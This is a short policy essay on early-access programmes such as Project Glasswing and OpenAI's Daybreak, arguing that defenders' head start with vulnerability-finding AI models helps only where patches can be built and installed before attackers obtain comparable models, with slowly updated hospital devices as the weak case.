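Developers can give defenders a head start by letting them use a dangerous model before anyone else. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose members maintain critical software and include Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. The project added 150 organisations in fifteen countries in June 2026. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar purpose.

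Early access helps defenders find flaws. In OpenAI's tests, Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion rate for finding, analysing and patching flaws to 100%. Its proof-of-concept exploits also help defenders decide what to fix first, since a flaw proven to be exploitable is more urgent than one that only looks dangerous.

But people still have to do the repairs. In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the most under-appreciated AI-driven threat was that AI would reveal how vulnerable organisations really are and that they would lack the capacity "to triage and respond", as quoted in The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’*. If a model finds 300 real flaws in its first week and the staff can repair ten a week, they can repair only 130 during a three-month head start, and the rest will take another four months.

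A finished repair then has to reach users. Early access protects them only if

**time to find + time to repair + time to install < head start + time until attackers have an equivalent model**

Suppose the right-hand side is seven months, made up of a three-month head start and four months until attackers can use an open-weight equivalent. If the maker takes two months to find and repair a flaw, a browser that updates itself within days is safe with almost five months to spare. A hospital device that takes a year to update is exposed for seven months.

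The hospital may even be worse off than without the programme, because each of the hundreds of patches gives attackers a clue for breaking into machines that have not installed it. Makers could reduce this problem by releasing patches in fewer, larger batches, but that would leave everyone else exposed for longer.

Whitehouse expects the country to be far better off eventually, after a painful period for organisations that cannot use AI for defence. That seems right for software whose makers can update it centrally, and Glasswing's first members were a sensible choice because several of them can update a great many machines. His forecast is less convincing for equipment whose maker is small or gone. Developers could give some of the remaining places to firms that maintain such equipment, and pay for engineers along with the access. Owners of machines that won't be patched in time should take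 them off the internet before patches for similar products come out.
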